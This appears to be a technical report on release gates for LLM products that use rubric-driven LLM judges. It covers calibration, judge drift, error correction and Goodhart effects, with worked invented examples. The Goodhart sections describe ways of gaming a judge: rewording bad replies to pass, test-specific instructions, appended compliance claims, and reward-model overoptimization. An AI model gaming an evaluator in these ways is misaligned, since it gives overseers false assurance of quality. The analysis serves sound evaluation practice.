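# Automated quality gates enforced on a standard that is still being revised

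## What a quality gate is and which of its parts can change

A quality gate is a checkpoint in software development where test results determine whether a new version of a product is released to users. In ordinary software, a test usually gives the program a known input and checks for one exact output. This works badly for products built on large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots), because the same question can produce a different answer on each run and many answers are acceptable. Their makers therefore use another kind of test. Someone writes down what counts as an acceptable answer, a grader (often a second language model) applies this standard to a sample of the product's answers, and the share that passes determines whether the version is released.

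Engineers call such tests "evals", a word that also covers public benchmarks. hamel.dev's *AI Evals* distinguishes benchmarks, which compare general-purpose models on shared tasks, from product evals, which test whether a particular system does what its makers want. A product's release gate mostly uses product evals.

### From test conversations to a decision

In this example, which uses an invented company and invented numbers, a support assistant answers customers' questions about orders, refunds and accounts. The company's engineers change the assistant every week or so, by rewording its instructions or moving it to a newer model. Each candidate version is a build. Before a build reaches customers, it must get through a gate made up of 200 test conversations, an LLM judge and a rule that 90% of the conversations must pass.

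A script plays the customer in the 200 conversations with the build, records the assistant's replies, and sends each conversation to the judge with a rubric. The rubric is the company's standard, the written statement of what counts as acceptable. It consists of four yes/no questions: does the reply deal with what the customer asked, does it agree with the refund policy, does it avoid promising anything the company does not offer, and is it polite? A conversation passes if the judge answers yes to all four, and the script counts the passes. The build is released if it reaches the threshold, which is the required pass rate and works out to 180 conversations. "Pass" can therefore refer to either a conversation or a build.

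A grader is whatever applies the standard to an output. It can be code, a language model or a person. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives an example in which code and a model both grade an agent's handling of a refund. Code checks that the ticket is closed, that the refund went through and that the agent verified the customer's identity. A model with a rubric assesses whether the agent showed empathy, explained the outcome clearly and followed the policy it had looked up. The guide describes code as fast and reproducible but prone to rejecting valid answers that take an unexpected form. It describes people as the gold standard but slow and expensive, and models as flexible but variable from run to run and in need of calibration against people.

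An LLM judge is a model-based grader, a large language model prompted with the standard. Its output depends on the model, the wording of the prompt, any worked examples in the prompt, the sampling settings and the code that turns the model's reply into a verdict.

Maiorano (2026), in *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate*, describes a working gate around a marketing-analytics assistant. Every time engineers merged new code, a workflow ran a bank of test questions against the build and computed five metrics, each with its own threshold:

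- task success, at least 80%
- preservation of context across turns, at least 90%
- response time, under 15 seconds for 95% of the tests
- safety, at least 95%
- evidence coverage (the share of answers needing a source that cite one), at least 80%

Maiorano's gate returned ROLLBACK and rejected the build at once if any metric fell below 70% of its target. A narrower miss returned HOLD, which left the decision to the engineers, and a build that met every target got PROMOTE. Over 38 runs in four weeks, the gate returned PROMOTE 36 times and ROLLBACK twice, both times because evidence coverage was 50%. *MERCI Cards* (2026), a deployment framework for high-stakes domains, also requires a system to clear a threshold on every dimension, because a system could fail on one and still have a passing average.

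Maiorano also had two people judge 60 of the test cases without seeing the gate's results. They agreed with the gate on 67% and 63% of cases. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree, was 0.17 and 0.00. Slowness explains much of the disagreement, because 16 of the 20 cases that the gate had failed were too slow, which people can't see from the text of a reply. It doesn't explain all of it, since an LLM judge in the same study rejected 9 of the 40 cases that the gate had accepted, for faults such as invented product features. This is a single-author preprint about one system, so the figures may not apply to other gates.

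### Advisory and binding gates

A gate is binding if a failing verdict stops a release without any further decision, and advisory if the verdict only informs somebody who decides. Ordinary software tools have long offered both. Sentinel, made by the infrastructure company HashiCorp, checks proposed changes to a company's computing systems against written rules. HashiCorp's *Policy as Code* lists three levels for a rule: advisory, soft-mandatory and hard-mandatory, the last of which is for situations that allow no override. According to HashiCorp's *enforcement levels*, operators choose the level when they deploy a rule, and the rule's text doesn't specify it, so a rule that restricts deployments to business hours reads the same at every level.

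Likewise, the company could switch the support assistant's gate from advisory to binding by changing only what it does with the result. The rubric, the judge, the conversations and the 90% threshold would stay the same.

Many real gates combine binding and advisory verdicts. In Maiorano's gate, ROLLBACK was binding and HOLD was advisory. *AGO AI Quality Gate* (Zeloni, Lo Conte and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from an Italian consulting firm, describes a gate for systems that use a client's documents to answer questions. Each metric runs in one of three modes. In observe mode the metric is only reported, in review mode a failure sends the case to a consultant, and in block mode a failure stops the release.

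The choice matters because graders make mistakes, and a binding gate enforces a mistaken fail without anyone reviewing it first. People whose work must pass also start to aim at the measure itself, which then tends to stop reflecting the goal (Goodhart's law).

### Four parts that can move while the product stands still

Even if nobody modifies the support assistant for three months, its result at the gate can still change, because four other things affect the result.

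| Part | In the example | A change that leaves the assistant untouched |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | The rubric of four checks | The company adds a fifth check: does the reply offer a way to follow up? |
| Grader | The judge's model, prompt and settings | The model's provider replaces it with a newer version |
| Test set | The 200 conversations | The team adds 50 conversations drawn from recent complaints |
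| Threshold | 90% of conversations | A manager raises it to 95% |

The rule for combining checks belongs with the standard, because whether all four checks must be Yes or only three changes what is acceptable.

Researchers have varied each of these parts while holding the others fixed, or nearly so. To test the standard, Asgari, Ying and colleagues (*Rubrics Carry the Standard*, 2026) had a judge grade security reports on synthetic cloud systems. They had planted the flaws in those systems, so they knew which reports were correct. With the judge and the reports fixed, the share of correct reports that passed ranged from 2% to 100% depending on the content of the rubric. Most of the checks behind the low pass rates required material that was not part of the task, such as a recommendation to switch off anonymous access. The fifth check in the table does the same to a good support reply. The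 paper is a preprint and the experiment had only 24 correct reports, but the range is too wide for sample size to explain.

The grader can change. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, also a preprint, Zhang and Yang (2026) kept the prompts and a pool of research proposals fixed and replaced one judge model, Mistral-Small 3.1, with its successor, version 3.2. After the swap, 59% of the proposals in the top 30% were different, and the newer version gave 93% of all proposals the same score. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) treat this as a measurement problem, because a change of evaluator can change a score even when the responses stay fixed.

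Maiorano's gate kept the same thresholds while its test set grew from 59 questions to 133. Task success never fell below 98.3% on the original 59 questions, but it dropped as low as 91.5% on the larger sets. Maiorano attributes the decline to harder questions but concedes that only a rerun on a fixed set could confirm this, since the assistant was changing too. The decline didn't affect any release because the threshold was 80%. At a 95% threshold, four of the runs on the larger sets would have failed, and none of the runs on the original set.

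Zeloni and colleagues simulated the effect of changing only a gate's threshold. Their gate estimates the probability that a new build is worse than the old one and sends the build to a person when that probability reaches the threshold. They applied thresholds of 0.50 and 0.40 to the same simulated test results. Among builds whose true pass rate had fallen by five points, the gate promoted 30% to 44% with the 0.50 threshold and 22% to 35% with the stricter 0.40 threshold, depending on the number of test cases.

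Outside experiments, several parts of a gate tend to change at the same time. Anthropic's guide reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of whether an AI agent can reproduce published research results. A researcher then found a grader that rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…", along with ambiguous task descriptions and tasks whose results nobody could reproduce exactly. After repairs, and with a less restrictive scaffold (the software that lets the model act as an agent), the same model scored 95%. The 53-point gain came partly from the grader, partly from the tasks and partly from the scaffold, which is arguably part of the product under test, and the two scores alone don't show how much each contributed.

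*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) is evidence that the standard and an LLM judge are separate parts, even though the judge has the standard only as text in its prompt. The paper used health conversations with a written criterion for each, and reversed the meaning of the criterion while leaving the conversation and the reply unchanged. A judge that followed the text would have reversed its verdict every time, but the verdict flipped in 17% of cases with Gemma and 32% with LLaMA. A small model wrote the reversed criteria. They were checked by hand, but some verdicts may still have stayed the same because the criteria were badly written. The result contrasts with that of Asgari and colleagues, whose judges followed their rubrics closely. How far a judge follows its text probably depends on the model and on how concrete the checks are. A team that rewrites its rubric has changed the standard, but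 it cannot assume that the verdicts have changed to match.

### Uncalibrated, drifted and revised

When a gate's results look wrong, teams tend to say the judge is "off". That can describe three conditions, each of which can occur alone.

A grader is **uncalibrated** if nobody has compared it with human judgment. In the vocabulary of metrology, the science of measurement, calibration means establishing how an instrument's readings relate to known values and then using that relation to turn a reading into a result (reproduced in IAS, 2022). For a judge, trusted human labels serve as the known values. The support company would have an expert label some of the conversations, count how often the judge fails a good one and how often it passes a bad one, and use those two rates to correct the reported pass rate.

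hamel.dev's *Using LLM-as-a-Judge For Evaluation* recounts a practical version of the comparison at the software company Honeycomb. An expert there gave pass/fail verdicts with written reasons, and the guide's author revised the judge's prompt until the two agreed on more than 90% of cases, which took three rounds.

A judge can be uncalibrated even when nothing about it changes. Zeloni and colleagues ran a cheap model, gpt-4.1-nano, as a judge with a frozen rubric on 1,200 answers from a public dataset. Its replies were never malformed and its explanations read plausibly, but its scores separated answers that kept to their sources from answers that did not with an AUROC of 0.60. This means that a randomly chosen good answer outscored a randomly chosen bad one about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of LLM essay grading, found that averaging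 repeated calls made a judge's score more stable but no more accurate. An uncalibrated judge may still be a good one, but its owners have no way to know.

A grader has **drifted** if its behaviour has changed while the standard has not. JCGM's *instrumental drift*, in the third edition of the metrology vocabulary, defines the term as "continuous or incremental change over time in indication", and a note adds that this change is unrelated to the quantity being measured. Suppose the support company calibrated its judge in March. In June it reruns the judge on the same recorded conversations with the same rubric, and 172 pass, down from 184. Since the conversations and the rubric are unchanged, the judge has drifted.

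A team that rents its judge from a provider often cannot tell whether the model has changed gradually or been replaced by a new version. This report calls both drift, though a metrologist might reserve the word for gradual change and treat a new version as a new instrument. *LLM Judges as Raters* calls hosted judges "mutable instruments" and reports that one upgrade within a model family shifted essay scores by up to 13% of the scale. A judge that has drifted can be calibrated again, as it would be if the company compared the June version with its expert's labels the next morning.

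A standard is **revised** when its owners deliberately rewrite it. The support company cuts its refund window from 30 days to 14 and changes the refund check to match. The judge's version and settings stay the same. The expert relabels the sample under the new policy and finds that the judge applies it correctly. Replies that passed last week now fail, and they should, because the company has changed what it accepts. The expert's old labels on refund questions are now wrong too, although they were correct when written.

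Different causes can look the same on the company's dashboard, which shows a score of 86% and a stopped build. The assistant may have got worse. The judge may have been too strict since launch, or may have become too strict last week when its provider updated it. The company may have tightened the rubric on purpose, in which case the lower score is intended. The test conversations may be harder, or the threshold may have risen since last month, when it was 85% and the same build would have passed. What does a pass or a fail mean while the standard, the grader, the test set or the threshold is still changing?

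## Why an uncalibrated grader gives unreliable release decisions

A gate can make the wrong decision even when its standard, judge, test set and threshold stay the same, because the judge's mistakes affect the pass rate. A judge can fail a good output (a false fail) or pass a bad one (a false pass). If one kind of mistake outnumbers the other by enough, the gate blocks a build that is good enough (a wrongful block) or releases one that isn't (a wrongful release).

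### How a judge's mistakes change the pass rate

A gate's reported pass rate depends on three quantities. θ (theta) is the share of outputs that a trusted expert would label good. q1, the judge's sensitivity, is the share of good outputs that it passes, and q0, its specificity, is the share of bad outputs that it fails.

The judge passes a share q1 of the good outputs, which adds θq1 to the pass rate. It also passes the bad outputs that it should have failed, which adds (1 − θ)(1 − q0). The expected pass rate p is the sum:

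p = θq1 + (1 − θ)(1 − q0)

The table applies the formula to two builds at the support assistant's gate, which uses 200 conversations and a 90% threshold. A strict judge grades the build that meets the threshold, and a lenient judge grades the one that falls short.

| | Strict judge | Lenient judge |
|---|---|---|
| Good conversations (θ) | 184 of 200 (92%) | 170 of 200 (85%) |
| Share of good conversations the judge passes (q1) | 95% | 99% |
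| Share of bad conversations the judge fails (q0) | 80% | 50% |
| Expected passes, good + bad | 174.8 + 3.2 = 178.0 | 168.3 + 15.0 = 183.3 |
| Expected pass rate (p) | 89.0% | 91.7% |
| Decision at 90% | Wrongful block | Wrongful release |

The worse build gets the higher score. Both judges would look accurate enough in an ordinary check, since they agree with the expert's labels on 94% and 92% of these conversations. Honeycomb's team stopped revising its judge at a similar level of agreement. High agreement doesn't make the gate reliable, because the decision depends on whether false fails and false passes cancel out.

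Setting p to 90% and solving for θ gives the share of a build's outputs that must be good for it to reach the threshold on average, which is 93.3% with the strict judge and 81.6% with the lenient one. A judge that passes only 89% of good outputs would block even a flawless build more often than not.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that an imperfect judge overstates the quality of builds below a certain true pass rate and understates it above that rate. The crossover is at (1 − q0) / (2 − q0 − q1), which is 80% for the strict judge in the table and 98% for the lenient one. Because the strict judge scores poor builds too high and good ones too low, it makes an improvement look smaller than it is.

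### Correcting the pass rate

If the company knows q1 and q0, it can run the formula backwards:

θ = (p + q0 − 1) / (q0 + q1 − 1)

This correction gives (0.890 + 0.80 − 1) / 0.75 = 0.92 for the strict judge and (0.9165 + 0.50 − 1) / 0.49 = 0.85 for the lenient judge, which are the true rates. The epidemiologists Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published it in 1978 for screening tests, which have the same problem when doctors use them to estimate how common a disease is.

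The company could also adjust the threshold instead of the pass rate. A build that is exactly 90% good would score 87.5% on average from the strict judge and 94.1% from the lenient one, so those thresholds correspond to 90% true quality. The arithmetic is the same, but this may be easier to explain to a team used to reading raw scores.

In practice the company has to estimate q1 and q0 from the calibration set, the conversations its expert has labelled. Both these estimates and the pass rate are uncertain.

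### Chance errors at the threshold

Even with a perfect judge, the pass rate would be uncertain, because 200 conversations are only a sample of what customers will ask. Suppose the judge never makes a mistake and a build's true pass rate is 92%. The build fails if 21 or more of the 200 conversations go badly, which has a 12% chance of happening under the binomial distribution. A build with a true pass rate of 88% has a 23% chance of being released.

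Adding the two imperfect judges gives these chances of a wrong decision:

| Build | Judge | Chance of a wrong decision |
|---|---|---|
| 92% good | Perfect | 12% (wrongful block) |
| 92% good | Strict | 62% (wrongful block) |
| 85% good | Perfect | 3% (wrongful release) |
| 85% good | Lenient | 84% (wrongful release) |

A larger test set reduces only the error due to chance. With 1,000 conversations, a perfect judge would block the 92% build only about 1% of the time. The strict judge would block it 83% of the time, up from 62%, because its scores would cluster more tightly around the wrong value of 89%. A team that adds test cases to fix erratic decisions can therefore make its gate wrong more often.

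### How many labels a correction needs

Lee and colleagues provide a confidence interval that covers both sources of uncertainty. With n test outputs, m1 calibration outputs that the expert called good and m0 that the expert called bad, the variance of the corrected pass rate is approximately

[ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² q0(1 − q0)/m0 + θ² q1(1 − q1)/m1 ] / (q0 + q1 − 1)²

The first term in the brackets comes from the test set, the second from the bad calibration outputs and the third from the good ones. The denominator magnifies all three, and does so more as the judge gets worse. The interval extends 1.96 standard deviations to either side, with slight adjustments for small samples.

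Suppose the company's expert labels 100 good and 100 bad conversations, and the strict judge passes 95 of the good ones and fails 80 of the bad ones. The judge then passes 178 of 200 conversations from the build. Correcting for the judge's errors gives a pass rate of 92%, but the 95% interval runs from 84% to 100%, so even after 200 expert labels the company can't say whether the build is above its 90% threshold.

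Lee and colleagues narrow the interval by choosing how many labels of each kind to collect. They start with a small pilot, such as ten good and ten bad outputs, to roughly estimate q1 and q0. They then set m0 to roughly (1/p − 1)√κ times m1, where κ is the judge's error rate on bad outputs divided by its error rate on good ones. For the strict judge, κ is 4, and a budget of 200 labels splits into about 160 good conversations and 40 bad ones. Most of the budget goes to good conversations because the build produces so many of them that a small error in q1 matters more than a large one in q0. With unlimited test conversations, the interval would extend 5.8 points either way under an even split and 4.7 under this one.

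The bad conversations are harder to find than the calculation suggests. If 92% of the build's conversations are good, the expert would have to read about 500 to find 40 bad ones. Companies are likely to take the bad ones from older, worse builds instead, and then the calibration set no longer resembles the conversations being graded at the gate.

Lee and colleagues also ask whether the expert's time would be better spent labelling the build's own outputs, without a judge. For a build that is 92% good, 200 randomly chosen expert labels give an interval of 3.8 points either way, which is narrower than either calibrated interval. If a judge is equally accurate on good and bad outputs, their result implies that it must be right about 94% of the time before calibration beats direct labelling for such a build. Below about 85% accuracy, calibration never does. They tested seven current judges on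 Chatbot Arena, a public collection of human votes between pairs of chatbot answers, and none was accurate enough, though GPT-4.1-mini was on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark. The advantage of a calibration set over direct labels is that the company can reuse it for the next build, provided the judge's error rates stay the same.

For a binding gate, the company may care less about the exact pass rate than about how often it releases a bad build. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) treat the release decision as a hypothesis test. The starting assumption is that the build is unacceptable, and the gate releases it only if the evidence against that assumption is strong enough. Their method converts the threshold using the judge's error rates, as above, then tightens it to allow for the limited number of test cases and labels. This keeps the chance of releasing a bad build below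 a limit the team chooses, such as 5%.

Allowing for uncertainty raises the rate of wrongful blocks. With the strict judge, 200 test conversations and the evenly split 200 labels, the converted threshold is 87.5%, and the allowance raises it to about 92.6%, or 186 passes. The build that is truly at 92% would reach 186 passes only 4% of the time, because 200 conversations contain too little information to separate 92% from 90% with that much confidence. In simulations with 100 human labels and 10,000 judge labels, Feng and colleagues found that every practical method they tried did worse than a test with exactly known error rates, so the shortage of human labels still hurt performance when judge labels were plentiful.

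### An audit of twelve essay graders

The judges in these examples have invented error rates. *LLM Judges as Raters*, a single-author preprint of August 2026, measured how far real judges depart from human scores and from each other. Its author fixed the hypotheses and most of the analysis before collecting any data. Twelve models from four providers scored 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam, and eleven of them scored another 1,400 essays in English. Each model graded each essay three times with the same rubric. (The twelfth model, Claude Sonnet 4, dropped out because its provider withdrew access between the two rounds.)

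The study focused mainly on severity, a grader's systematic tendency to score lower than a reference does. On ENEM's scale of 0 to 1,000, the most lenient judge, Llama 3.3 70B, averaged 30 points above the human scores and the most severe, Claude Sonnet 4.6, averaged 189 points below them, a spread of 219 points on the same essays. The human scores are an uncertain reference point because they came from essay-correction websites that don't identify each essay's grader, but this doesn't affect the spread between judges. Two trained people graded every English essay, and their average severity differed by at most 1% of the scale, while the spread between judges was 15% to 33%.

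All twelve judges nevertheless looked about equally good by the usual measure, correlation with human scores, which fell between .47 and .56 on the ENEM essays. Correlation measures whether two graders' scores rise and fall together, so adding a constant to one grader's scores or subtracting one leaves it unchanged. If people give three essays 620, 700 and 780 points and a judge gives each 189 points less, the correlation is a perfect 1. With a pass mark of 600, the judge fails all three essays that the people pass.

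Yes/no verdicts have a similar problem. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, Ravikumar (2026) compared several ways of deciding whether a product that a model had recommended really existed in a shop's catalogue. F1, a common accuracy score for such labels, barely distinguished two of them. A rule that answered "yes" every time scored 0.782 and a text-matching rule scored 0.785, although the first overstated the share of real products by 36 points and the second understated it by 22.

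Averaging repeated calls made the judges' scores steadier but no more accurate. Averaging reduces only the error that varies from call to call and leaves each judge's severity unchanged. Repeated calls accounted for 7.8% of the variation in ENEM scores, while differences in severity between judges accounted for 16.7%. By the study's criterion, nine of the twelve judges were consistent enough on a single call, and the other three needed two. A majority vote can also make a mistake more likely. If a judge wrongly fails a reply nine times out of ten, the majority of three independent calls will fail it 97% of the time.

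In an exploratory analysis outside the registered plan, the audit also tested how a judge's severity affects pass/fail decisions and how much calibration helps. With a pass mark of 600, Amazon's Nova Lite, the most severe of the cheap judges, failed many essays that had passed by the human scores, and these false fails made up 56% of the whole set. The author then used 100 human-scored essays to estimate how far Nova Lite's scores fell below the human scores on average, and added that amount to every score. False fails dropped to 10% of all essays, but false passes rose from 1% to 16%, because the increase also lifted weak essays over the pass mark. A gate counting passes would have reported a pass rate 55 percentage points too low before calibration and 6 points too high afterwards.

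The remaining errors come from disagreement about individual essays, which an offset can't remove. About a quarter of the essays still got the wrong pass/fail verdict, and the author concludes that none of the twelve judges is fit to make these decisions alone. A release gate can tolerate such errors somewhat better, because it needs the right total rather than the right verdict on each output. But the offset itself may vary with quality. On two of the four sets of English essays, the judges scored weak essays relatively high and strong ones relatively low. The pattern reversed on another set and was absent on the fourth. Where the offset varies with quality, one that is right on average is wrong for a build that is much better or worse than the calibration sample.

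Severity also changed with every new version of a judge that the audit examined:

| Change of judge | Shift in average ENEM score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

All five shifts were larger than chance would explain. A team could not plan for them, because two successive Sonnet updates moved scores in opposite directions. A school that regraded the same essays after the second Sonnet update, the source of the 13% shift mentioned earlier, would have seen its average fall. Recalibrating on 100 essays for each version removed this false decline on average, though a single recalibration could still be off by 13 points either way. The models all ran on one hosting platform, so a shift could come from the model or from how the platform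 ran it.

Agreement with people clearly changed in four of the five cases. The author had predicted that updates would change severity but leave agreement about the same, which would have made them hard to notice. Checking severity directly was still more efficient. This check uses an anchor set, a fixed group of outputs with fixed human labels that the team regrades from time to time. Twenty anchor essays were enough to detect four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time, and the smallest shift needed about 100. The section on replacing the grading model covers how a team finds out why a judge has shifted.

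Rubrics with several checks, such as the support company's, may also be subject to what psychologists call a halo effect. When a judge scored five aspects of an essay in one call, its scores partly reflected a common impression. Using a separate call for each aspect roughly halved the effect in a test on six inexpensive judge models. The audit found no convincing evidence that the effect was larger in models than in trained people.

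### Where the correction breaks down

The audit shows that errors remain even with a calibrated judge. The Rogan–Gladen formula also has limits, and the most common is probably a shortage of labels. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) applied it to the difference between two experimental conditions, with 48 calibration items for each. The resulting interval included zero, so the corrected figures could not show which condition had the higher rate.

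With very few labels, the formula can return impossible values. The corrected pass rate exceeds 100% whenever the observed pass rate is higher than the estimated q1. If the strict judge, with its estimated q1 of 95%, passed 192 of the 200 conversations, or 96%, the corrected pass rate would be 101.3%. For a film catalogue where models rarely invented titles, Ravikumar's sample contained only three confirmed inventions, and three of the four corrected rates of invention were below zero. Lee and colleagues cut their intervals off at 0% and 100%. This gives a usable range, but a team should still look at the uncut value, because an impossible result may mean that the calibration doesn't fit the build.

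No correction is possible if the verdict is unrelated to quality, because the formula divides by q0 + q1 − 1 (Youden's J), which is then zero. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026), a preprint from the company Lumivate, describes a gate on an agent that takes food and drink orders. The gate flagged none of 100 test conversations, and human reviewers then confirmed 23 distinct defects in them. In a set of 220 conversations, the gate's judge noted a suspected bug in 125, but the release verdict depended only on crashes and fixed assertions, not on the judge's scores. Although the case comes from one product and the company's own reviewers, it is a reason to check how a gate's verdict is computed before estimating any error rates.

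The correction also assumes that the judge makes mistakes at the same rate on the calibration set as at the gate. Lee and colleagues prove that their estimate, unlike several alternatives, stays unbiased when the share of good outputs differs between the two. A difference in the kind of output is more serious. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked seven judges to pick the better of two answers, one of which contained a planted flaw. On a subset of difficult pairs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest overall accuracy, 89.7%, but was right only 59.2% of the time when the flaw was an omission. If the support company calibrated such a judge on replies with false statements and the next build's flaws were mostly omissions, its estimate of q0 would be far too high.

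Researchers sometimes have to accept this risk. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a judge to decide whether items from two reviewers of a scientific paper were similar. In calibration, the judge recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The paper also applied the resulting correction to pairs from two human reviewers, although the calibration set contained no such pairs. It describes the assumption that the correction holds for them as plausible but untested. The essay audit gives some reason for caution, since 5 of 11 judges changed noticeably in severity between the Portuguese and the English essays. The wording and structure of the rubric can also change a judge's strictness, as discussed later.

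A judge's error rates can differ even between two systems that answer the same questions. The preprint *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but when Mistral Large judged the answers, Gemma appeared 12.7 points less accurate. A correction that used the same error rates for both models widened this false deficit to 33 points, with an interval entirely below zero. The judge was much worse at telling correct answers from incorrect ones for Gemma (J = 0.09) than for Qwen (J = 0.38), so the shared rates were wrong for both. The correction then magnified this error by dividing by a small J.

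Using separate error rates for each model avoided the confident wrong answer, but gave an interval from −64 to +53 points. An alternative estimator, PPI++, did better. It starts from the share of correct answers in the human-labelled sample and uses the judge only to adjust that figure, with less weight on the judge when it is poor. PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but by about 15 points, three times the true difference. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) also compared these methods and, by Fiedler's account, found PPI++ more efficient than the Rogan–Gladen correction.

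These were two unrelated models, and successive builds of one product are probably more alike. But the support company sometimes moves its assistant to a newer model, which may write in a style that changes the judge's error rates. If the company calibrated its judge on the March build and applies the same q1 and q0 to the June build, it is sharing error rates between two systems, which failed for Fiedler. To check whether that is safe, the company needs its expert to label some of the June build's conversations, which reduces the saving that made the judge attractive.

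## How pressure to pass changes what a pass means

Correcting for a judge's mistakes assumes that its error rates stay the same from one build to the next. A binding gate gives engineers a reason to keep changing a build until it passes, and their changes can alter those rates. Suppose the support assistant handles 85% of conversations well. The strict judge passes 95% of good conversations and 20% of bad ones, so the pass rate is 83.8% on average. The engineers then rework the assistant's instructions until its bad replies sound more like good ones, and the judge now passes 70% of bad conversations. The average pass rate rises to 91.3%, above the 90% threshold, although the assistant still handles only 85% of conversations well.

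### Goodhart's law and its four variants

The economist Charles Goodhart described this problem in 1975. In the early 1970s, central banks in several countries had tried to control inflation by targeting quantities that had a stable relationship with it. *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) reports that in most cases the relationship broke down once the quantity became a target. Goodhart concluded that a pattern found in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes" (quoted in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024). The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote the best-known version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

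Thomas and Uminsky summarise a taxonomy by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant that sorts the reasons the law can hold into four variants: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

Regressional Goodhart comes from random error. A very high score usually takes good luck as well as good quality, so the highest scorers are on average worse than their scores suggest. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives a formula for normally distributed quality and error: the real share of a candidate's lead over the average is the variance of true quality divided by the combined variance of quality and error. Suppose the company's builds have true pass rates that average 88%, with a standard deviation of 2 points, and the judge never makes a mistake. Sampling 200 conversations adds an error of about 2.3 points, so about 43% of any lead is real. Builds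 that score 94% have an average true pass rate of 90.6%, and those that just reach the 90% threshold average 88.9%.

In extremal Goodhart, the measure and the goal are correlated over the usual range but not beyond it. Replies that quote the refund policy may agree with it more often than replies that paraphrase it, so ordinary builds that quote more tend to give better replies. A build that pastes the whole policy into every reply would pass the judge's policy check but leave customers searching for their answer.

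Causal Goodhart occurs when the measure and the goal are correlated but changing one doesn't change the other. For example, the assistant might mention an order number mainly when it has found the right order, so replies with order numbers tend to solve the customer's problem. If engineers instruct it to mention a number every time, a judge that treats the number as a sign of relevance will pass more replies, but the assistant won't solve any more problems.

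In adversarial Goodhart, someone games the measure on purpose. An engineer under pressure to release could write special instructions for the situations in the 200 test conversations, or have the assistant end each reply with a statement that it has followed company policy.

A larger test set shrinks only the regressional effect. The other three would persist with unlimited test conversations of the same kind.

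### When further pressure is useless and when it does harm

El-Mhamdi and Hoang studied what happens to a goal as selection on a measure of it gets stricter. They write the measure as M = G + ξ, where G is the true goal and ξ is the discrepancy. Selection keeps only the candidates with the highest M. Under what they call the weak Goodhart's law, M and G are no longer correlated among those candidates, so selecting harder is useless. Under the strong law, the correlation is negative and selecting harder does harm.

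In their model, the outcome depends on how often very large errors occur. When quality and error are both normally distributed, the correlation approaches zero so slowly that the decline hardly matters in practice. If quality has an upper limit and errors follow an exponential distribution, which makes large errors somewhat more common, average quality among the selected candidates rises and then levels off. If errors follow a power law, under which huge errors are rare but far more common than under a normal distribution, average quality rises at first and then falls back to the level random selection would give.

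The fall comes from a property of power laws: the larger an error already is, the further it is likely to go. For candidates of quality g that reach a high bar m, the expected score is

m + (m − g) / (β − 2)

where β, which is above 3, describes how quickly large errors become rare. The expected score is higher when g is lower. A poor candidate needs a large error to reach the bar at all, and a large error tends to overshoot, so among candidates above the bar the highest scores tend to belong to the worst ones.

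El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rough limit on how selective one can safely be when errors have heavy tails. If the measure and the goal have a correlation of 0.9, selecting fewer than the top 49% of candidates can be counterproductive. At a correlation of 0.99, the limit is the top 14%, and selecting the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995.

These results assume that the size of the error doesn't depend on quality. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops this assumption. In the normal case, if quality varies more than error does, the correlation vanishes among top scorers but quality keeps rising, which the paper calls a benign Goodhart's law. The paper also constructs a heavy-tailed case where large errors occur mostly on poor candidates. Stricter selection then drives quality to its minimum, and does so faster when the tail is lighter. To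 predict the outcome, a team would therefore need to know both the weight of the tail and whether its judge's errors favour bad builds.

The harmful case can arise even though a pass rate can't exceed 100%, because the damage from a bad build has no such limit. Two builds could both score 91%, with one slightly clumsy and the other promising refunds the company doesn't owe in a situation the test set doesn't cover. El-Mhamdi and Hoang argue informally that even if test scores have no long tail, the discrepancy can have one because the harm does. They concede that their theorems don't cover this case, since error and quality are then unlikely to be independent.

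Gao and colleagues had earlier observed both the rise and the fall in experiments on reward models, which are trained to predict which answers people prefer. Because human labels were expensive, they used a large reward model to supply the "true" score and trained smaller ones on its labels to serve as the measure. As they optimised answers against a small model, the true score rose and later fell. Regressional Goodhart alone can't explain the fall, because under their formula true quality always increases with the measured score.

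The true score also fell through selection alone, without any training or any attempt to fool the reward model. In a method called best-of-n, a model writes n answers and the researchers keep the one the reward model scores highest. The true score followed the curve d(α − βd), where α and β are constants fitted to the data and d = √(log n − (n − 1)/n) measures how far selection shifts the answers from what the model would normally write. The curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and then declines.

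### Repeated attempts at the same gate

A gate also selects, since the company releases the builds that pass and reworks the ones that don't. Suppose a bad build has a 10% chance of passing. With a perfect judge, this would be a build with a true pass rate of a little under 87%. Its engineers change something that makes no real difference, such as the wording of a greeting, and submit it again. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of seven passes is

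1 − 0.9⁷ = 0.52

or 52%. To keep the total chance at 10%, the gate would have to limit each attempt to a 1.5% chance.

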